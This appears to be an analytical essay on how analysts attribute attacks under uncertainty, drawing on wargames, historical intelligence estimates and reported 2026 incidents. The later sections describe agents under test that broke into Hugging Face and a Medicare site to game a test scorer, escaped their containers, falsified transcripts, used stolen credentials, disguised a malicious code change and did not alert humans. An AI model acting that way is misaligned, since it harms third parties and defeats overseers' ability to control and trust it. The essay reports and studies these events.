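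The volunteers came from the general public, more than half of them in Australia, so defence secretaries may do better. The experiment also included no sentences with "almost no chance", the term that matters most for an AI explanation. Wintle and colleagues note that people read the same phrase differently depending on how severe the outcome is. Readers may therefore misinterpret a phrase that describes something as alarming as an AI inside a military supply network, but the size and direction of the effect are unknown.

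The UK and NATO also define probability terms by numerical ranges, but with their own terms and cut-offs, so the same word in an allied report may mean something different. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues built scales from the numbers people already associate with each term. Readers understood these better than the scales of the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence Intelligence.

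Words for probability can also imply what the reader should do. "Almost no chance" sounds like advice to forget the matter, while "a small but real chance" sounds like advice to take precautions, though both could describe 2 per cent. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that verbal probabilities convey implied recommendations more clearly than they convey probability, and that numbers do the reverse. It also found that a forecaster who gave an event a low probability kept more credibility by using a number if the event happened, and by using words if it did not. An analyst who expects to be right that no AI was involved therefore has a slight personal incentive to use words, which are vaguer.

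Numbers seem to make decision-makers more careful. In Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, national security professionals who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather information, than those who received them in words. But when the professionals made the estimates themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate among them. That overconfidence is a good reason to check analysts' numbers, though only a weak reason to withhold them from the reader.

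Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, warns that decision-makers may misunderstand how confidence levels relate to probability terms. "Low confidence" in the AI estimate means only that the figure is poorly supported and might move either way. The secretary might instead take it to mean that an AI was even less likely than stated, or that the analysts secretly thought it was more likely. The reason given in the draft's fourth sentence is meant to prevent this mistake.

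Decision-makers may also trust their own judgment too much. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) draws on 63,130 estimates from 1,894 military and civilian officials of more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements that the officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 58 per cent of the time. Ninety-six per cent of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain in every judgment. They were especially prone to false positives, or believing things that weren't true.

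If the secretary is "90 per cent sure" that a foreign state altered the orders, he should therefore give other explanations much more than a 10 per cent chance. The result does not show how much of that probability should go to an AI. A tendency towards false positives could just as easily make him too quick to accept that a runaway agent was responsible, if someone suggested it. Friedman recommends considering several hypotheses at once, and he found that two minutes of training made officials significantly less overconfident.

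These were quick, intuitive survey answers, and analysts writing reviewed reports may behave differently. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were too cautious. The secretary may receive a cautious estimate from his analysts and then replace it with his own much bolder one.

### Exercises with an unknown attacker

RAND has tried to find out what a government would do if it had to act before knowing whether an AI was responsible for an attack. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs, beginning in spring 2025, of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. Players played senior US officials advising the president. In the first turn, a cyberattack by an unknown attacker had struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles.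 In the second turn, set a week later, investigators had confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their motives.

In every run, players first asked who was behind the attack and whether China was involved. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks before the agents spread. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

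Players therefore looked for "no-regret" options, meaning measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The name isn't quite accurate, because disconnecting a data centre harms its users even if it was not compromised. The players seem to have recognised this, since they also asked for estimates of the side effects of emergency measures.

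They also wanted the government to be able to trace an AI agent to its owner, to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and to discuss a rogue agent with China through a back channel set up in advance. The analyst in the logistics case cannot do the first two, so the assessment depends heavily on the developers' records.

Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 seats across the four runs, seven as principals (the most senior decision-makers) and ten as staff. Analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the other 33. The mix ranged from 11 officials and no analysts in the fourth run to one official and 11 analysts in the third. RAND chose many of the players because they knew or cared about AI policy, so the players probably took a rogue AI more seriously than an ordinary cabinet would.

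The exercise is good evidence that attribution determines which response people prefer, because the pattern appeared in all four runs. It is poor evidence of how likely officials are to think of an AI unprompted, because the first turn mentioned shutting down systems to contain AI agents and the exercise was part of a series about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks). RAND's report doesn't state how many players favoured each culprit or how probable they thought it was. Players then learned who was responsible in the second turn, with a certainty that an analyst is unlikely ever to have. The designers also changed the scenario slightly between runs.

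In *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri (2025) varied the certainty of attribution in three wargames at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The players again formed a mock cabinet committee.

| Attack | Suspect | Confidence in attribution | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout in winter | Russia | Very low | A few, indirectly |
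| Poisoned water in Chicago | China | Low | Some, with thousands poisoned |
| Breach of the Hoover Dam | Iran | High | Thousands |

Players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was responsible. They wanted immediate military strikes against Iran. In the Russian case, some refused to act without firm attribution, but another said, "We should be willing to jump the gun." The number of deaths and the strength of the adversary also differed between the cases, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of certainty. Harding and colleagues acknowledge this and would like to run more games that vary one factor at a time.

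The China game is the most worrying for anyone who thinks an AI might be responsible. Attribution there was also weak, but China was threatening Taiwan, and the crisis seems to have reduced players' doubts about who had poisoned the water. They mentioned Taiwan 50 times and Chicago 11 times. A convenient enemy with an obvious motive could reduce doubts in the logistics case too, particularly if the orders changed during a period of tension. Suspicion of that enemy might be reasonable as a prior, but it would not be new evidence about the server.

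Most players in all three games also said the attacker's intent didn't matter. One argued that anyone who puts lye in drinking water knows that people will die. By that reasoning, a cabinet might hold a state fully responsible for an agent that had strayed from its target, even after analysts had established that no officer chose the logistics network. In her paper, the analyst should separate the question of whether that would be fair from the question of who chose the act.

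In 2026, RAND Europe ran related exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which criminals exploited a government-backed AI model. The players knew this, so the exercises reveal little about how officials choose among culprits. But officials could not assess the model independently and had to rely on its developer's account, which could be biased. The same problem would arise if the analyst asked a company whether its agent had altered the orders, so a company record that clears the company deserves less weight than one that incriminates it.

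### When a 2 per cent explanation should change a decision

The secretary can take a precaution against an AI without believing that one altered the orders. Let *p* be the probability that an AI acted on its own, *L* the loss that a measure would prevent if one did, *B* the measure's expected saving under all other explanations, and *C* its cost. The measure is worth taking if *p* × *L* + *B* is greater than *C*, so the break-even probability is (*C* − *B*) / *L*.

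All the figures in the next table are invented, and one unit stands for a million pounds of damage or its equivalent.

| Measure | Cost *C* | Saving under other explanations *B* | Loss prevented if AI *L* | Net gain at 2% | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask AI developers for their records | 1 | 0 | 200 | +3 | 0.5% |
| Isolate the logistics network for a day | 20 | 15 | 500 | +5 | 1% |
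| Delay retaliation by a week | 25 | 18 | 1,000 | +13 | 0.7% |
| Shut down every military network | 500 | 40 | 2,000 | −420 | 23% |

The probability assigned to the AI explanation can decide what the secretary should do. If he ignored that explanation, he would reject all four measures, because the drawbacks of each outweigh its benefits under the other explanations. At 2 per cent, three of the measures become worthwhile, but at one in 100,000 none is. The higher probability strengthens the case for the delay most, because a strike on the wrong country could also destroy the cooperation needed to contain the agent, as RAND's players feared with China.

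This calculation uses only the average probability, not how well founded it is. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that in classical decision theory a well-established 2 per cent and a very uncertain 2 per cent justify the same choice. This supports the analyst's use of an ordinary average of her colleagues' priors, provided she really thinks each is equally likely to be right. Low confidence still affects whether to wait for better information and whether the secretary can defend an action that harms people.

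With this method, someone can justify almost any measure by imagining a large enough loss. If *L* for the general shutdown were 100,000 instead of 2,000, the break-even probability would fall below 0.5 per cent. The secretary should therefore demand as much evidence for the size of the loss as for the probability. He should also apply the same reasoning to the other explanations, because a foreign state left undisturbed in the network might do terrible damage too. The shutdown itself could leave troops without fuel.

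The break-even figures also show when the colleagues' disagreement about the prior matters to the decision. One colleague's final estimate is about 3 per cent and the other's is about one in 300,000, so they would give the secretary opposite advice on the first three measures. If he is considering only the general shutdown, both would advise against it, and the analyst can send the paper without settling the prior.

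## Past estimates that faced an unprecedented or unlisted explanation

No experiment has tested how analysts judge a cause without precedent, so the closest evidence comes from three real cases. In 1962 US agencies doubted that the Soviet Union would do something it had never done before. In 1981 the US government reported a kind of warfare with no known precedent, and missed a harmless explanation for its main physical evidence. In the third case, the illnesses known as Havana syndrome, the agencies disagree about whether an unknown weapon exists.

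### Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 Soviet ships began delivering arms to Cuba much faster than before. On 19 September US intelligence agencies jointly issued Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, published as the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). The agencies believed that the Soviets mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They thought light bombers, submarines and more short-range missiles might follow. They saw that missiles able to hit American cities would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but judged that deploying them in Cuba would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and with Soviet policy as they understood it.

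The correct explanation was therefore on the list, but it is less clear how probable the drafters thought it was. In their conclusions, they ranked a submarine base as more likely than missiles, but gave neither a probability nor a level of confidence. A cable from the day before (*Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18* in the State Department's archive) summarises the draft as calling missiles "unlikely" unless Soviet policy changed radically. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimate, later remembered the wording as "highly unlikely". Under Directive 203, "unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, and the nearest equivalent of "highly unlikely" means 5 to 20. Zlotnick's later replay of the evidence gave 25 per cent for mid-September.

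On 14 October an American aircraft photographed the missile sites. Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, admitted that his office had reached the wrong conclusion but defended its reasoning. The office had no direct evidence. The CIA's inspector general later found eight reports that might have referred to the missiles, among more than a thousand that observers had supplied over six months. Kent thought that two or three of the eight should have made analysts stop and think, but none of those had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong.

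The drafters therefore fell back on Soviet behaviour. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises and must have known how angry Americans were about a communist Cuba. Kent wrote that the pattern of their foreign policy "shouted out its negative". When Khrushchev backed down on 28 October, Kent felt partly vindicated, because the analysts had judged the American reaction correctly and Khrushchev had not. The analysts had missed the deployment because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

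This defence is weaker than it looks. The forecast depended on how Khrushchev expected the Americans to react, and the analysts could learn little about that from their own view of America. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, found no sign that anyone had tested the assumption that Moscow understood American feeling about Castro. The estimate says only that the Soviets "evidently" recognised the danger of American intervention. According to Smith, Khrushchev feared an invasion of Cuba and calculated that the United States would not dare to act once the missiles were operational.

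If so, the missiles served the purpose that the drafters had attributed to the Soviets. Kent conceded that his office had not considered whether Moscow might see long-range missiles as a stronger deterrent to an invasion. The drafters had treated "defending Castro" and "building a strategic base" as competing explanations, although both could be true, so every sign of a defensive purpose seemed to count against missiles. The overlapping columns in the matrix for the altered orders cause the same problem.

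Smith recommends a structured technique such as ACH for spotting a break in a historical pattern. The experiments give little reason to think that ACH would have corrected this estimate. A key assumptions check looks more promising, because the estimate depended so much on one premise. Kent was sceptical of red teams. One intelligence service had set up a mock Kremlin staff that included former Communists, and they produced impeccable Marxist solutions that no Soviet leader would have considered. He also warned that analysts who always presented the worst case would either bore their readers or frighten them into a bad decision.

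Kent wrote that even after the first relevant reports came in, a revision in early October should at most have softened "highly unlikely" and added a sentence or two about the new uncertainty. His office reopened an estimate only when firm evidence pointed to a significant departure from it. That rule spares readers frequent small corrections, but it can also leave an outdated judgment in place while weak evidence accumulates, as it did in Zlotnick's replay.

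The CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* counts the estimate among the greatest blunders of its kind in the history of US intelligence, while Smith notes that a few intelligence officers deny it was a failure. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, had told a National Security Council group on 10 August that he expected missiles, and he kept to that view even though his own experts disagreed. He was right, but that alone doesn't show that his method was better, because when many officials hold different opinions, one of them will often be right.

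### Yellow rain

In the late 1970s refugees from Laos began telling American officials in Thailand that aircraft had sprayed their villages with poison. Most were Hmong, a highland people from whom the CIA had raised an army to fight the communists. They often described a yellow liquid that fell like rain, and some handed over leaves and bark with yellow spots. In September 1981 the secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced that samples from the region contained trichothecenes, poisons produced by moulds. The United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying them to its allies.

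*The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) points out that the charge, if true, described the first military use of toxins. A lack of precedent had weighed heavily against the possibility of missiles in Cuba, but it did not stop the agencies from accepting the toxin charge. In July 1981 an army toxicologist, Sharon Watson, noticed that the refugees' symptoms resembled trichothecene poisoning. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota then reported finding the toxins. In February 1982 another Special National Intelligence Estimate called Soviet-supplied toxins the "one hypothesis that best fits all the evidence". Its drafters admitted that they lacked scientific proof of the Soviet role but found the case "thoroughly convincing".

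The drafters also thought they had found a precedent in Yemen's civil war in the 1960s. Reports from that war described similar symptoms, so they suggested that the Soviets had probably used the toxins there too. But they identified the poison in Yemen largely by the resemblance to the disputed cases, so the precedent added little independent support.

Army doctors who interviewed refugees in 1979 had considered malaria, dengue fever and a vitamin deficiency. Haig's report to Congress in March 1982 no longer included these possibilities. It compared the symptoms with those of trichothecenes and six known chemical weapons. According to *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008), it made no comparison with natural illness, smoke inhalation or blast injuries. In effect, the report considered only weapons as explanations and did not allow for the possibility that the yellow spots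 were harmless.

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, examined a sample under a microscope and found mostly pollen. When American officials disclosed the pollen that November, they said it helped the poison lodge in the lungs. Watson called the result a "very clever, clever mixture". Nobody would have predicted pollen from the toxin explanation, so finding it should have counted against that explanation, but the officials treated the pollen as part of the weapon.

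Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, then found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia. No two spots had the same mixture, even on one leaf, so a factory-made weapon was very unlikely. In April 1983 the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson and a colleague brought 35 specialists together to review the evidence. By the end they were fairly sure that bees were involved but could not say how. One of them suggested telephoning Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand. Seeley concluded from a description of the spots that they were bee faeces.

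The following March, Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee specialist watched it happen near Chiang Mai. The bees flew too high to be seen easily, and within a few minutes they dropped hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more.

The explanation the analysts missed had precedents. In 1976 villagers in Jiangsu, China, saw similar showers, and some took them for poison from aircraft. Chinese scientists published the true cause in 1977, but Western investigators did not hear of their article until 1983. Katz and Singer (2007), in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, trace the first scientific account back to Charles Darwin. However much probability the analysts had reserved for "something else", they would still have needed to ask an entomologist to find the answer.

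The laboratory evidence also weakened. The Minnesota laboratory had found toxins in nearly 40 per cent of about 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims. But it had previously worked with large amounts of the same toxins, which made contamination a serious risk. The US Army's laboratory found none in 251 environmental samples, and Porton Down found none in about 70 samples of various kinds.

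A 1987 report from the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center listed 24 positive results (16 per cent) among 146 people whom investigators had identified as controls. At face value, a positive test was only about 2.4 times as likely in an alleged victim as in a control, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of samples differed in other ways. The government had said that every control was clean, which would have made a positive test look almost conclusive.

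The yellow spots were almost certainly bee faeces, but researchers still disagree about whether aircraft dropped some other substance. As of 2008 the US government had not withdrawn its charge. Katz and Singer reanalysed a large body of declassified evidence and conclude that it "strongly supports" the use of chemical or biological weapons, but they don't make a definitive judgment. Meselson and Robinson conclude that nobody used any, apart from riot-control agents. Tucker considers the question unresolved and suggests that an unidentified incapacitating chemical might have been involved.

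Defenders of the charge argue that the toxins had broken down before the later tests. Tucker cites a US naval researcher who found that trichothecenes disappear from leaf surfaces in less than a week. That fits poorly with the Minnesota laboratory's results. Its highest reported concentration came from a sample that arrived seven months after the alleged attack, and neither Porton Down nor the US Army found any toxin in their portions of that sample.

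Defenders also point out that the reported attacks matched known military operations, but this is weak evidence because the dates were unreliable. When American investigators questioned three neighbouring Hmong families in 1984, the families could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months. In a war zone, it would be easy to find an operation that matched such a loose date. The investigators also met a resistance leader who had lived for eight years on Phu Bia mountain, the supposed centre of the attacks in Laos, and had never seen any evidence of one. The toxin charge has therefore lost most of its support, but poor testimony can't prove that no chemical was ever used.

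### Anomalous health incidents

In late 2016 American officials in Havana began reporting headaches, dizziness and strange sounds, and colleagues in other countries later reported similar experiences. US agencies, which call these cases anomalous health incidents, considered whether a foreign adversary had used an unknown weapon or surveillance device. They also considered pre-existing medical conditions, ordinary illnesses and environmental causes. Such a weapon, like an AI acting on its own, had no confirmed precedent.

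In the intelligence community's assessment of March 2023, five agencies judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible, two with moderate to high confidence and three with moderate confidence. Two others judged it "unlikely" with low confidence, partly because of gaps in the intelligence. The agencies had found no credible evidence that an adversary possessed a device that was causing the symptoms. How much this counts against a weapon depends on how likely they were to find one if it existed.

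In the January 2025 update, five agencies kept their judgment of "very unlikely", but two changed theirs. One judged there was a "roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had used a novel weapon or prototype to harm a small number of the people who had reported symptoms. The other judged there was a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had developed such a device, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in the reported incidents. Both agencies had low confidence in their judgments.

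Translated into Directive 203's percentages, the agencies' answers ranged from 5–20 per cent to 45–55 per cent. Their real disagreement was smaller, because they were not all judging the same claim. If a weapon had caused five cases out of a thousand, an adversary would have harmed someone but would not be responsible for the incidents in general. The defence secretary's question is ambiguous in the same way, since an AI agent could have altered a few of the orders during the same weekend that a state altered the rest.

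The agency that assessed possession separately from use gave its readers more information. An analyst could do the same by stating first how probable it is that any agent could have reached the supply network, and then how probable it is that one altered the orders. Nobody has established who was right about the illnesses, so the case isn't yet evidence for or against reasoning from precedent.

### What three chosen cases can show

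In the 1962 Cuba estimate, analysts gave too little weight to an act without precedent. In the 1981 yellow rain charge, they gave too much weight to a weapon without precedent, when the yellow spots came from an ordinary event they didn't know about. A rule that analysts should always take novel explanations more seriously would have helped with Cuba but done harm with yellow rain.

Analysts could make either error with the altered orders. They might dismiss the AI explanation because no AI has ever done such a thing, which is how the drafters reasoned in 1962. They might also accept it because the changes came at machine speed, and so rely on a matching symptom as officials did in 1981. The true cause might be a fault in the ordering software that one of the supplier's engineers would recognise at once if someone asked her.

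These three cases can't show how often reasoning from precedent fails, because historians and agencies study estimates that went badly wrong, and these were included because they were failures or disputes. Suppose analysts give each of 500 unprecedented acts a 10 per cent probability, and 50 of them happen. The probabilities were right on average, but people will write case studies about the 50 surprises and hardly anyone will write about the other 450. If 200 had happened, the probabilities would have been badly wrong, but a reader who saw only the most famous surprises could not tell the difference.

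Kent, whose office produced between 50 and 80 estimates a year, said in his own defence that formal estimates had correctly predicted what a foreign government would do "in hundreds of cases". Precedent probably explains much of this success, because governments usually go on behaving as they have before. The CIA analysts who doubted in 1969 that the Soviet Union was about to attack China were also right, but they are remembered only because they were taking part in an experiment.

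Still, "hundreds" is the recollection of the man in charge, and he did not say how many of those estimates concerned something unprecedented. Some failures may also have gone unnoticed. Outside scientists discredited the February 1982 estimate on yellow rain by obtaining samples and later forcing the release of official documents. If they had been unable to check it, the estimate might now be counted as a success. Wrong attributions of a computer failure could also go uncorrected, since outsiders rarely see the logs.

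Kent's successes in predicting governments also give little support to confident claims about what an AI agent would never do. He thought forecasts of a foreign leader were reliable when the leader was sane and well informed, had to discuss the decision with advisers, and knew his country's traditions and interests. These conditions narrow what a leader is likely to do. An AI agent does not have to consult anyone before it acts, and analysts know much less about what normally restrains it.

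An agency could use its own archives to measure how often estimates were wrong when they called an outcome unlikely for lack of precedent. It would take a random sample of these estimates and check what happened. The sample would need to include several hundred, because if 5 per cent of such judgments are wrong, a sample of 20 would contain no errors more than a third of the time.

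## How the AI incidents of 2026 were attributed

In July 2026 investigators faced a question much like the defence secretary's, and this time they found the answer. AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. Both companies published accounts, so readers can compare what each believed on a given day with what it learned later.

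### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI's own agents

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish. The evidence for an agent was strong. The log held more than 17,000 events, the work had run across many short-lived computing environments, and the software around the model looked like a kit for security research. Hugging Face did not know which model was involved. It said the model could be either a "jailbroken hosted" model, which runs on its developer's computers but has been tricked into ignoring its rules, or an "unrestricted open-weight" model, which anyone can download and run.

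Both possibilities imply that someone had directed a model to attack Hugging Face. The company referred to "the attacker" and reported the matter to law enforcement. It did not mention that the agents might have come from a developer's own tests. The omission is understandable, because people had misused a hosted model in this way in the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected a year earlier.

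But leaving out a possible explanation can change how investigators read the evidence. They should expect to find a security-research kit if the agents came from a laboratory's security test. Hugging Face also wrote of separating real damage from "decoy activity", which assumes that someone wanted to mislead. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later found that most of the roughly 17,600 actions had failed. Some of the supposed decoys may also have been failures.

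On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI already had evidence from which it could have learned much more, and its technical report lists several earlier signs. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a server that supplied software packages, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders correctly traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

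Late on 4 July the agents used the package server so heavily that it became unavailable. The next day staff found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the agents' message board or understand its significance.

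On 27 June, staff had identified the right culprit but misjudged the danger. A matrix of competing hypotheses would not have helped them, because they already knew who was responsible. They needed to ask what agents that had already got into one server might do next, which is a question for high-impact/low-probability analysis.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by accident. On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI to investigate another break-in on its own systems. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. It had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server and the same account at the outside service. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison,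 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

The three links differed in strength. Two intruders can steal the same password, so OpenAI was right to conclude from the matching credentials only that a common cause was possible. The server name was far more specific, because an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to use it. But an OpenAI employee, or a hacker who had broken into the company, could also have sent traffic through that server.

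The agents' transcripts made those explanations much less plausible. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). All or nearly all of the agents had started with ExploitGym tasks, and their instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw in a test program. By tracing a sample of 100 messages, the investigators estimated that these agents produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant traffic on the message board. The transcripts show that the plan developed in the agents' own discussions, although a person could in theory have written some of the remaining messages.

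| Evidence | Who held it | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of actions across short-lived environments | Hugging Face | An agent system did the work |
| Matching credentials, server name and outside account | Each company held half | The attack passed through OpenAI's research systems |
| The agents' tasks and instructions | OpenAI | Nobody had assigned the attack |
| The agents' written reasoning | OpenAI | Why they attacked, and that many recognised it was outside their task |

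Hugging Face could tell from behaviour alone that an agent was behind the intrusion, but it needed the developer's records to learn whose agent it was and that no human had directed it. OpenAI calls the intrusion the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. An analyst can therefore no longer assign a low probability to an unauthorised AI intrusion merely because there is no precedent.

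### Why the agents attacked

Even an outsider who knew whose agents they were would probably have got the motive wrong. OpenAI says the agents wanted to cheat on the test by finding its solutions online. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. According to an AI model's classification of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR had no time to check these classifications closely and thinks the two motives often overlapped, so the exact shares deserve little weight.

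The agents had already worked out how to generate the code that proves a task complete, which is better evidence against the simple explanation that they were stealing answers. They held back from using it because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained the wrong way. About 700 agents joined an attack on another company largely to learn how to get past this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI did not run.

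Nobody gained from the attack, and the agents' reason for it depended on a false belief recorded only in their transcripts. In the logistics case, an agent might have changed the dental clinic's orders for a reason just as hard to guess. The lack of a sensible motive should therefore count little for or against the AI explanation.

The transcripts also corrected an early impression of what the agents understood. On 29 July Forlini wrote that the models might not have considered their work cheating. She quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He had noticed that it made every destructive request to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result. That is good evidence that the agent avoided damage, but not that it thought it had permission.

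METR found that agents often recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner because it regarded this as manipulating a person to gain access, and the agent that had proposed the email complied. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

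A model's written reasoning may not fully reflect what causes its actions. OpenAI tries not to train its models on this reasoning, so they are less likely to have learned to write what graders reward. The passages in which agents admit exceeding their task are also more credible than excuses would be, because the agents had nothing to gain by admitting it.

### Transcripts that the agents had altered

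A developer's records can settle whether a person directed an agent only if the agent has not rewritten them. The agents in this case expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. They eventually broke out of their containers and replaced part of the software that ran their commands. A transcript could then show one command while a different one ran. In one trial, the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST" for a command that should have printed "REAL".

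METR found clear signs of such alterations in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. The examples it found were all small tests and easy to spot, but more skilful alterations would have been harder to detect. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, yet METR found false outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different logs from the ones METR received. Investigators who request a developer's records should therefore ask which copy they are getting and what the agent could write to.

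The alterations do not undermine the finding that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents wanted to look honest to a scorer, so they had a reason to hide misconduct but not to invent it. Hugging Face's own logs also support the account of the main events. The altered transcripts are more likely to hide something worse than the investigators found than to show an attack that never happened. METR considers even this unlikely, because if the agents could tamper without leaving a trace, it would expect to also see some attempts that were more advanced than crude tests but still detectable.

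The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI collected it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the cluster that ran the package server. METR saw agents try to delete messages before then but saw none succeed, and it did not have the transcripts from the later break-in. METR thinks agents probably did not materially alter the copy, but it cannot rule this out. Investigators of the altered military orders should therefore keep their copies where no agent on the network can reach them.

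### A suspect model among the investigators

Three people had six days at OpenAI's offices to analyse more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. That was too much for them to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and nearly all the rest ran on an unreleased research model.

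METR reports several errors by the analysis agents. One missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. In one incident, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change a harmless description. The analysis agent that summarised the incident did not make clear that this behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Another analysis agent, asked to review the case, replied that the summary might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, because other agents had approved it.

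METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol in a deliberate lie but doubts that it would have noticed one. This matters most for findings that something did not happen. METR's finding that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to escape detection by humans, for instance, came from a GPT-5.6 Sol scan. If the scan had only an even chance of revealing any serious attempts that occurred, a clean result would only halve the odds that there had been any. It hardly matters which model found the word "SPOOFTEST" in a transcript, because a person can open the transcript and see it. Investigators can therefore use a suspect model to find incriminating evidence, but they should not rely on it to clear anyone.

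Investigators could reduce the problem by giving the same transcripts to models from different developers and reading a random sample themselves. This would not remove errors that all the models share. Hugging Face had fewer models to choose from, because commercial models refused to analyse its logs, which contained real attack commands. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Hugging Face did not yet know which model had attacked it and thought that it might be an open-weight one, so it could not rule out GLM-5.2 itself.

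Human investigators made mistakes too. METR's team at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects and learned only on the third visit that this was an agent's name. OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts for the first two visits, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. It supplied nearly 1,200 for the third, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR substantially revised its report as it received more data.

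OpenAI also set the dates for the investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced decisions about drafting and redaction. OpenAI's claims about how limited the misconduct was need more outside support than its admission of the attack, and METR could provide only some of that support.

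### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face knew that something had broken in, but the Australian government did not know that an OpenAI agent had entered a website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister released in November.

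Early on 19 June, Australian time, OpenAI was testing an agent internally by having it research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, on 10 September.

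The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it the following afternoon. It described a "security vulnerability", which may have made it look like a routine tip about a software flaw. On 15 September the agency confirmed the vulnerability existed. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email. In the messages, officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

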